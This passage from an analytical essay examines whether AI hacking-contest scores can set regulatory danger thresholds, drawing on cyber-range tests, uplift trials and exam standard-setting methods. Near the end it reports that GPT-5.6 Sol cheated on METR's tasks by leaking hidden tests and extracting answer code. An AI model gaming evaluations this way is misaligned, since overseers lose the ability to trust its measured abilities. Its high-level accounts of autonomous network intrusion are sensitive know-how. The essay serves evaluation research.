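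- Not knowing whether a flaw exists. Contest organisers promise that there is one, which makes the score overstate the danger. Real attackers may spend days on software that has no usable flaw, and they have to decide when to give up.
- Active defenders. The score overstates the danger, because in most contests nobody notices the attack, cuts the player's connection or repairs the flaw halfway through.
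- Staying hidden. Players can make as much noise as they like, so the score again overstates the danger. The difference matters less if the attack is over before anyone can respond.
- Long chains of steps. Most contest problems need only a few steps, so the score overstates the danger. A model that completes each step 90% of the time and can't retry would finish a 32-step attack only about 3% of the time.
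- The cost of mistakes. A wrong flag costs a player a few seconds, while a failed break-in can alert the victim. The score overstates the danger, except for attackers who don't mind being caught or can simply move on to another victim.

A short calculation shows how much mistakes can matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure gets the attacker thrown out for good with probability d, the chance of eventually getting in is

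P = s/(1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))

A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt (s = 20%) always gets in eventually if it can keep trying after each failure. If a quarter of its failures get it thrown out, it gets in half the time. If every failure gets it thrown out, it gets in only 20% of the time.

Most of these omissions make contest scores overstate the danger, but the scores can also understate it, because contest problems demand ingenuity that many real attacks don't need. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and the attackers' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools searched quickly, cheaply and exhaustively. A model that fails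 every hard contest problem could still help with attacks like these.

### Looking for a flaw that may not be there

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, measured how much it helps a model to be told where to look. They set up 15 real web applications, with 110 flaws in total, and eight simulated company networks. The best of the six AI systems they tested was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks when given only the address of an application, and 33.0% when given more concrete hints, which at their most detailed named the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each.

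On the company networks, where GPT-5.5 had to spread from one machine to others, hints raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. Hints multiplied its odds of success by about 2.6 on the web tasks and 1.9 on the networks (0.9 and 0.6 logits). Contest players get part of this sizeable advantage from the start. But GPT-5.5 still failed two thirds of the web tasks with hints, so not knowing where to look was only part of its difficulty.

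Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) found a much larger gap. The consulting firm, which sells cyber services to the US government, asked models to find a planted flaw in a small program and a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. Models of all kinds scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but nine leading models scored zero on the real one. Only Anthropic's strongest models found it, and only Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it.

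The real flaw was subtler and sat in far more code, so the test can't show how much of the gap came from the flaw being planted. One model, though, analysed the right component correctly and then dismissed it as safe. A contest player at that point would have known there was a flaw somewhere and would probably have looked again.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other range involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

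With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate range, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22 of 32, which covers about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI thought an expert would need for the whole attack. By that estimate, the last ten steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes each for the first 22. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

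By then, Opus 4.6 had scored 93% on the contest problems in *Cybench* at the first attempt, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. A regulator who judged the model by that score would have greatly overrated its ability to complete a long attack.

The gap didn't last. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. It also succeeded every time on AISI's six longest puzzle-type tasks, which take an expert at least eight hours each. GPT-5.5 did almost as well on those tasks, succeeding every time on five of them, but it finished the corporate range in only 3 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in none.

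With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference between 6 and 3 (the p-value is about 0.37). But a real difference of that size would barely change puzzle scores. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model couldn't retry, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98.4%. An evaluator would need about 900 attempts by each model at single steps to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. These figures are rough, because models can retry and some steps are much harder than others, but they show why evaluators can learn so little about long attacks from contest scores near the maximum.

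The results also depend on how much the attacker spends. In the study of seven models, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, which almost any criminal could afford.

Estimates of human time are no more certain for ranges than for contests. AISI's estimate for the corporate range rose from 14 hours in the study to roughly 20 hours a few months later. Both ranges were also easier to attack than a real network, because the model started with access to the network and nobody defended the network.

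### Adding defences

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. Its designers gave it strong security controls and deliberately planted no route for an attacker. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.

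The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login. They had to take over the research division's Windows systems by recovering the administrator's scrambled password. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

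*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher than 78%, at least on this network.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company. It had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. And a mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network. Real networks contain mistakes like that too, so exploiting one is a realistic skill, but this one left the range less well protected than AISI had intended.

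The most important difference from a real attack is that no security team was responding. A team would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra during a typical run, and it is unclear how well the model would have avoided detection. The NCSC says that the AI attacks it has seen are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that this may change. Liu and colleagues likewise found that models triggered decoy machines and left warning signs.

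Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose company sells AI agents for security work, tested what happens when someone does respond. They ran an AI attacker against the same networks with and without AI defenders:

| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags captured | None |
| 30 machines | All flags captured | None |
| Military intelligence exercise, 16 machines | All machines compromised | None |
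| Corporate exercise | Nearly all machines compromised | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

The results for the first two networks come from the most effective of three ways of deploying the defenders, and may be due more to quick repairs than to catching an intruder. Attacks on those networks lasted 60 minutes, and the defenders finished their first round of repairs within about 15. In a real company, changing settings on every machine that quickly might stop staff from working. Still, the same attacker, with the same contest score, could capture every flag or none, depending on the defence.

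### Novices with chatbots, then with agents

A contest score describes a model working alone, but a threshold may also depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model's help. AISI commissioned RAND to measure uplift in a randomised trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave three chains of hacking problems to 157 novices and people with some technical background. Half could use AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half could not.

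On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among those who finished a problem, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Few of these differences were statistically significant.

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. If the two skill groups were about equal in size, each comparison involved roughly 39 people with AI and 39 without. Assuming about half the participants succeed, a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 30 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. An 18-point gain among novices could be real and still not be statistically significant.

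AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as AI helping them get started and stay motivated. Refusals reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages.

In April 2026 RAND gave the same problems to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours and access to chatbots from August 2025.

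The follow-up had no human participants, so RAND is inferring that novices could do the same. The inference is reasonable because the person running the agent needed to know so little. In at least one case, a model benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

These studies give a reason not to set a threshold by how much people struggle with a problem when a chatbot is helping them. A regulator who read only the trial could have concluded that novices could not solve the harder problems, although agents had already made that possible by the time RAND published it. But both studies used contest-style problems with no defenders, so neither shows how many novices could now attack a real company.

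### Real software and live networks

The best evidence that contest skills carry over to the real world comes from finding flaws in real software, the part of an attack most like a contest problem. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which they used to look for flaws in their own products. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model didn't find any entirely new types of flaw.

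The rise doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, so the companies may have found more flaws mainly because they searched harder. The results for curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, support that explanation. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So models were skilled at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, when their contest scores were already rising.

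Finding a flaw is still only part of an attack, so a model's skill at finding flaws doesn't translate directly into harm. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), in early November 2026 Linux kernel maintainers had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in the previous month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. Attackers may need time to adopt the new models, and defenders are using them to fix flaws first.

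Comparisons with human testers on live systems are rare. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a university network of about 8,000 machines, in which a group of AI agents called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human participants. The agents had to find their own way around a real network, which no contest requires. But with only ten people in the comparison, the agents' true rank among such testers could be anywhere from just above average to the very top. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported a similar gain on its own systems, saying the latest models had done a year's worth of this kind of testing in under three weeks.

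AISI tried something similar on a copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff and several models found real problems, including a mistake in the cloud settings that let an attacker impersonate other users. All of these searches had the owner's permission, so the models didn't have to stay hidden. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

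Technical skill is also a poor guide to which human attackers are most dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The attacker's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, explaining about 8% of its variation. The accounts with the highest scores tended to use Claude for work inside a network they had already entered, such as moving from one machine to another. The attacker with the maximum score used 30 known techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers, but had built software that let Claude carry out most of the operation by itself.

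This evidence is limited because Anthropic designed the risk score, Claude graded the attackers' sophistication, and the sample includes only people who got caught. It also concerns the skill of people using AI rather than that of the AI itself. But it fits the results from the ranges, where models that were about equally good at isolated technical problems differed in how well they combined their solutions into an attack.

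### Do the same models come out on top?

A contest score could still be useful if models that do better in contests also do better in operations. AISI and Irregular have each compared the same models on short tasks and on longer attacks:

| Models | Short, isolated tasks | Longer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% and 94% on network attacks, 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws | 59% and 27% on multi-stage scenarios |
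| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About equal | GLM-5.2 only level with the older Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | About equal | V4-Pro below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5 |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the figures for Astra and Sol. Astra led on both kinds of test, but the short tasks made the two models look much closer than they were. Zero Energy separated them completely, even though Sol scored almost perfectly on OpenAI's contest problems.

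The two open-weight models tied with closed models on short tasks but fell behind on AISI's corporate range. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. A regulator who used only the short tasks would have placed DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind the leading closed models, but on the range it did worse than a model seven months older that hadn't been among the leaders.

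Irregular also tested evasion, or avoiding detection. Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, although Astra was much better at nearly everything else. The two might therefore do about equally well in an operation where avoiding detection was the main obstacle, whatever their contest ranks.

Booz Allen scored 18 models on finding flaws and on how far they got in attacking a monitored company network. The two scores have a high rank correlation, 0.85, but eight of the models scored zero for finding flaws, and nearly all of those did badly on the network too. Among the other ten, the correlation is only 0.44, which is very uncertain with so few models. Kimi K3, for example, scored 38 for finding flaws and 38 on the network, whereas Muse Spark 1.1 scored 20 and 56. A later edition of Booz Allen's report revises some of the rankings.

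Half of the flaw-finding test used real software, so its score isn't a contest score either. But we would expect the pattern if general ability drives both scores. Such tests easily separate weak models from strong ones but are much less reliable for ranking the strong ones, which are the models a regulator will mostly be looking at when deciding on a threshold.

Booz Allen also found that better software around a model can change how models rank. With a purpose-built attack system, Claude Sonnet did about as well as Claude Mythos.

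Even experts' predictions of difficulty can fail on real systems. Irregular sorted its real-software challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models failed every challenge in a fourth, hardest group, so the difficulty labels had some predictive value. But they would have been almost no help in predicting which of the other challenges Sol could solve.

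### Why a shared ranking doesn't give a level

Suppose that the ranking did carry over perfectly. A regulator would still have to work out what contest score corresponds to a dangerous ability. One simple assumption is that the log-odds of success in a real operation rise in a straight line with contest ability θ:

ln(odds of success) = αθ + β

Here α is how much a gain in contest ability helps in the operation, and β covers everything else, such as defenders and the length of the attack. For any positive α, a model that ranks higher in contests also ranks higher in operations. But the chances of success can be very different:

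| α | β | Success if θ = 2 | Success if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | −4 | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | −8 | 12% | 73% |

The contest results are the same in all three rows, but both models are dangerous in the first, neither succeeds often in the second, and only the stronger one succeeds often in the third.

Evaluators can estimate α and β only by running the same models in contests and in operations, and the models must succeed at those operations some of the time but not always. Sol completed Zero Energy 0% of the time, and both versions of Astra completed it 100% of the time. Any steep enough line that crosses 50% between Sol and the Astra models fits these results, so they show only that the crossing is somewhere in that gap. AISI's corporate range was more informative in May, when Mythos Preview finished it 60% of the time and GPT-5.5 30% of the time, but by then both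 models were close to the maximum score on the puzzle-type tasks.

The value of β also depends on the target. Adding an AI defender to the 30-machine network reduced the attacker's captures from every flag to none. In this formula, that is a large drop in β with no change in θ. The same contest score could therefore imply little danger to a company with a fast security team but near-certain compromise for a small hospital with nobody watching its network at night.

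## Turning a difficulty level into a threshold

If a regulator wrote "six hours" into a rule, a developer wouldn't know whether its model had crossed the line, even if the human difficulty scale were sound, models were placed correctly on it, and researchers knew how contest ability translated into break-ins. The regulator must also specify whose six hours the rule means, how often the model must succeed and on how many problems, what budget the model gets, and how far below the dangerous level to set the cut-off. Contest data don't settle any of these choices, some of which can change the result severalfold.

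### Whose hours, and how often

Evaluators already use several human standards. METR times professionals who are new to the task. *Cybench* records the fastest team's time. The *Security Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that predicts how AI will develop, defines a "hacking horizon" by the time a top professional team of five would need. If five people can divide a job perfectly, an hour's work for the team is five hours' work for one of them, and more for an ordinary professional. The same model could therefore have a horizon of one hour by the *Security Forecast*'s definition and over five hours by METR's.

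The right human comparison group depends on the harm. If evaluators worry that a model could replace scarce exploit writers, they should time exploit writers. If they worry that a model could help amateurs do professional work, professionals' times are much less useful than a list of the problems that amateurs can't solve at all.

The success rate used to set a threshold should depend on how many tries the attacker gets. METR's time horizons are several times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%, but neither rate is based on attackers' circumstances. A criminal who can try a method that works 5% of the time on 45 similar targets has a 90% chance of getting into at least one. A spy who gets only one try needs a model that usually succeeds.

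An average success rate also doesn't show how many problems a model can solve. Suppose model A always solves 15 of 30 six-hour problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance of solving each one on any attempt. Both average 50%. If the threshold is 80% reliability on at least ten problems, A crosses it and B doesn't. If the rule allows ten attempts per problem, B solves nearly all of them and A still solves 15. A regulator therefore has to specify both the reliability required on each problem and the share of problems on which it is required.

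### How much the model may spend

In the Lyptus study, a fivefold increase in the token budget raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, as The Decoder reported. At Lyptus's doubling time since 2024, a gain that large would take about ten months.

Part of that rise may not be due to the extra tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* says that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. If the reruns started from scratch, they also gave the model a second chance. A model with a 40% chance of solving each task would solve 64% of them in two attempts, even if the larger budget made no difference.

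AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* provides better evidence. It describes tests that AISI and Irregular ran with much larger token budgets than usual. On AISI's tasks, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

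AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the budget doubles. At that rate, the model would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens, so whether a regulator counted it as dangerous would depend on the token budget the tester chose. The larger budget isn't a serious obstacle for an attacker, since AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

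Even a small increase in the spending cap can move a model across a threshold. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of a hard version of *Cybench* with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. If the threshold had been 80%, the extra $1.30 per attempt would have moved the model across it.

Refusals can distort a score far more. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, while Luna, a smaller model in the same family, scored 79.5%. Sol refused 90.6% of the attempts and succeeded on all the rest. It is the safer model only against attackers who can't get around its refusals, but a regulator who looked only at the scores would have considered it safer overall.

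One sensible budget is the amount the attacker would otherwise pay a person. AI 2027 uses this limit when it requires the AI to cost no more than the human team. If a security professional charges $100 an hour, the budget for a six-hour problem is $600, enough for about 60 of AISI's average runs. Irregular proposes a related measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A model that succeeds in 5% of its $10 runs costs $200 per success, a third of the professional's fee, although a score of 5% sounds harmless.

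AISI and Irregular found that as the token budget grows, the cost per success first falls, because short runs rarely succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can set the budget where the cost per success is lowest. This would make the budget less arbitrary, though it suits an attacker who can try many times, such as a criminal, better than one who has a single attempt, such as a spy.

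### When models outgrow the test

AISI takes the opposite approach in its time-horizon tests and deliberately keeps the budget low, capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. If a model solves nearly everything, the fitted success curve stays above 80% across the range of the tasks, and the data don't show where it would fall to that level.

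The budget cap makes models fail often enough to compare them, but the resulting horizon applies to models under a restriction that no attacker would accept. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the cap probably also makes progress look slower than it is.

Even with the cap, AISI is running out of hard tasks. Its longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. A model with a 61% chance on each of those six would solve them all about 5% of the time. A model that solves all six could therefore have a true success rate anywhere from roughly 61% to 100%, which could be below or above an 80% threshold. Lyptus's tasks seem to be shorter still. The longest in the online summary takes 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour horizon is extrapolated beyond any task the model attempted.

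In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But a regulator still couldn't use the suite to enforce a 40-hour threshold, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows what can happen near the ceiling. METR (2026) tested it on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's horizon therefore depends on how METR scores these runs, and the intervals around the estimates are also very wide:

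| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The range is so wide because a few long tasks determine where the curve falls to 50%. The curve falls early if cheating on those tasks counts as failure, but hardly falls over the task lengths in the suite if it counts as success. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks and had to fit the curve almost entirely to shorter ones. As a result, the interval extended to 11,400 hours, over five years of full-time work.

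METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. A numerical threshold would not have helped here, because the evaluators had to rely on judgement anyway.

### Adding a safety margin

A cut-off also has to be set below the dangerous level, because models improve and tests underestimate their abilities. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to estimate an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months, then assessed whether those abilities would be dangerous. The estimate relied partly on the trend in time horizons.

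The same reasoning gives a rough margin for a hacking threshold. Suppose an eight-hour horizon is dangerous and a developer needs six months to prepare safeguards. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' horizon would grow 2.4-fold in those six months. If attackers spend more on tokens than evaluators do, the true horizon may already be 3.4 times the measured one, as in the Lyptus study. Dividing eight hours by both factors gives a cut-off of just under an hour.

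The measurement may also be too low. The top of METR's interval for Sol, under its usual rule, is about 3.5 times the estimate. Allowing for an error of that size would lower the cut-off to about 15 minutes, close to the 16 minutes AISI measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 80% reliability in 2025. Few people would want to hold back every model released since then. This calculation is too cautious, because the errors are unlikely to all be that large at once, but even the one-hour cut-off is only an eighth of the dangerous level.

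### How exam boards set a pass mark

Exam boards have long had to decide how much ability is enough, and they don't expect difficulty data to decide it for them. A common method takes its name from William Angoff, an American testing researcher who described it in 1971. For a nursing exam it goes roughly like this:

1. The board recruits judges who know the work and the candidates, such as experienced nurses.
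2. The judges agree on a description of the borderline candidate, who only just deserves to pass.
3. For each question, each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly.
4. The board adds up each judge's estimates and averages the totals. The result is the pass mark.

Many boards then show the judges how real candidates did and let them revise their estimates.

For five contest problems, one judge might give a borderline dangerous model chances of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of solving each one, which add up to an expected 2.5 problems. Another might give 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 35%, or 3.6 problems. The cut-off would be about 3 of the 5. This method has an advantage over a fixed score because the cut-off adjusts to the problems. If the organisers chose harder ones, the judges would give lower chances and the cut-off would fall, while the standard stayed the same.

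In the bookmark method, the board arranges the questions from easiest to hardest, and each judge marks the point at which the borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly falls below some level, usually two thirds. Contest data would provide the order, but that order has to be right for models. The level matters too. If a problem has a slope of 1, requiring a two-thirds chance instead of an even one raises the necessary ability by 0.69 logits, which makes the equivalent human time about 76% longer on *BRIDGE*'s scale.

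The hard part is describing the borderline candidate. A definition of "borderline dangerous" would have to specify a harm, an attacker, a target and its defences, and how much extra harm is too much. Solve times can help judges estimate a model's chance of solving a problem, but they don't help with this definition. Nurses have also worked with many barely competent colleagues, whereas nobody has comparable experience with barely dangerous models, and a model's profile of strengths may look nothing like a person's.

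In the contrasting-groups method, boards set a pass mark using real candidates instead of imaginary ones. Supervisors say which candidates are competent, and the board places the pass mark between the scores of the two groups. OpenAI has in effect sorted two models this way, rating Sol below Critical and Astra at Critical. On Irregular's real-software challenges, Sol solved 15% and Astra 38%, so any cut-off between those scores would separate the two models. On OpenAI's last contest set, Sol's near-perfect score left almost no room for a cut-off above it. With only one model in each group, the cut-off would mostly reproduce OpenAI's judgement about them.

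### From contest problems to ransomware losses

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt to connect contest problems to harm. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they estimated the yearly damage without AI, then asked how the estimate would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular benchmark problems.

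Their example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. They break in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, steal data, encrypt the company's systems and demand payment. The yearly loss is

L = N × A × P × H

where N is the number of groups, A is the number of attacks each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attack succeeds, and H is the harm per success.

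Murray and colleagues calculated P by splitting the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For attackers without AI, they estimated a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running malicious code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of spreading through the network, and 80% of encrypting the data, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying these gives 11%, and including easier steps, such as collecting the data, lowers P to 6.4%.

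Each successful attack causes about $0.8 million in harm. Roughly 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, which averages $165,000 across all victims, and recovery costs another $650,000 per victim. If 10 groups make 200 attacks each, 128 succeed, causing losses of about $102 million a year.

To include AI in their risk model, Murray and colleagues used *Cybench* and BountyBench, a set of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to suppose that an AI could solve a given problem and every easier one, and to estimate each factor in the risk model. The experts then discussed and revised their estimates. This is almost the reverse of the Angoff method, in which judges predict how a candidate will answer exam questions, because the experts started with assumed test results and predicted what the AI could do.

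Human experts covered only the ransomware case, so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of expert. Its most likely values for ransomware give the following picture, if each group still makes 200 attacks:

| | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest problems in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14.1% |
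| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | About $240 million | About $470 million |

Multiplying the most likely values is crude, and Murray and colleagues warn against it. They instead drew thousands of random values from each expert's range. But the simple multiplication shows how a regulator could convert a tolerable loss into a benchmark score. If society would accept losses of $300 million a year from this kind of attack, the threshold lies somewhere between the AI of late 2025 and AI that solves the hardest problems.

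The threshold could easily lie elsewhere. If late-2025 AI added twice as much to losses as the simulated experts thought, the yearly total would be about $380 million and models would already have passed the cut-off. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. Even the estimate without AI is very uncertain. Murray and colleagues' range for the number of groups is 1 to 40, and that alone moves the yearly loss from about $10 million to $410 million. With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' range for the chance of getting in was 18% to 93%.

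The human experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought AI would bring in new groups by doing the technical work. Others pointed out that joining a ransomware operation takes money and reputation. LockBit, once the largest such operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and contest problems don't measure whether a gang can afford that.

Converting scores into the experts' levels introduces further errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 *Cybench* problems, so Murray and colleagues treated it as able to solve the 20 with the shortest first solve times, the longest of which was 45 minutes. The experts had considered only five of the problems, and the hardest of those five that the model was treated as able to solve had a first solve time of 11 minutes. The calculation therefore used the experts' estimates for an AI able to solve problems up to that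 11-minute level.

BountyBench shows the problem more clearly. The best AI system solved five problems, which Murray and colleagues had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. They added the ranks to get 113, noted that ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest problems. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. An AI with that record might help attackers more or less than one that solves the 14 easiest, and the calculation doesn't show which.

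The weakest step is connecting the benchmarks to crime. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no objectively verifiable data" connecting benchmark scores to changes in these risks. They used *Cybench* for ransom negotiations partly for the tenuous reason that its cryptography problems might indicate how well an attacker could encrypt data. They also left out improvements in defence and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

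The approach is still better than writing "six hours" into a rule and hoping it corresponds to something harmful. Anyone who disagrees with the result can change the factor they dispute and see how much the result changes. Uplift trials could also replace some of the experts' guesses with measurements.

### Three uses of a contest score

How much error is acceptable depends on what happens when a model reaches the cut-off. Suppose acting on a harmless model costs F, and failing to act on a dangerous one costs M. Acting is worthwhile if the probability p that the model is dangerous satisfies

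p > F/(F + M)

If a missed danger would cost $1 billion, spending $1 million on further testing is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.1%, assuming the tests would catch the danger. A delay that costs the developer $200 million is worthwhile only if p exceeds about 17%. The same contest score could easily justify the tests but not the delay.

**A trigger for closer testing**, like the one in Magic's policy, can be useful even if it produces many false alarms. With a trigger at eight hours, METR's three estimates for Sol would all have led to the same decision, so nobody would have needed to settle how to treat the cheating. But the trigger fails if a dangerous model scores low, for example because it refuses most of the problems or runs out of tokens.

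**Ruling danger out** requires stronger evidence than setting a trigger, because developers would treat a low score as a reason to stop looking for danger. A trigger can be one of several alarms, so it doesn't have to catch every dangerous model by itself. To clear a model on its contest results, a developer has to show that nobody could do the harm without being able to solve the problems. Writing new exploits for a hardened browser may require that ability, but reusing stolen passwords doesn't.

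The test also has to give the model every advantage, including a large budget, good software, repeated attempts and no refusals. Overestimating the model's ability only leads to further tests, while underestimating it may lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model. A small number of failures is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails 60 independent attempts could still have a success rate of almost 5%, which is enough for an attacker with many targets. Once models solve nearly every problem in a set, as they now do with older contest sets, those problems can no longer rule out dangerous ability.

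When OpenAI is unsure whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it has sometimes assumed that it has, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Under such a policy, a contest score can help show that a model is below the threshold, and the developer adds safeguards if it doesn't.

**The threshold itself** leaves the least room for error, because mistakes in either direction have serious consequences. A score that is too high may keep a harmless model off the market for months, and one that is too low may lead to the release of a dangerous model. Evaluators can't handle uncertainty by always erring in the same direction, as they can with a trigger. If the cut-off were 40 hours, Sol would score well below it when cheating counts as failure and well above it when cheating counts as success, and its developer would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower figure.
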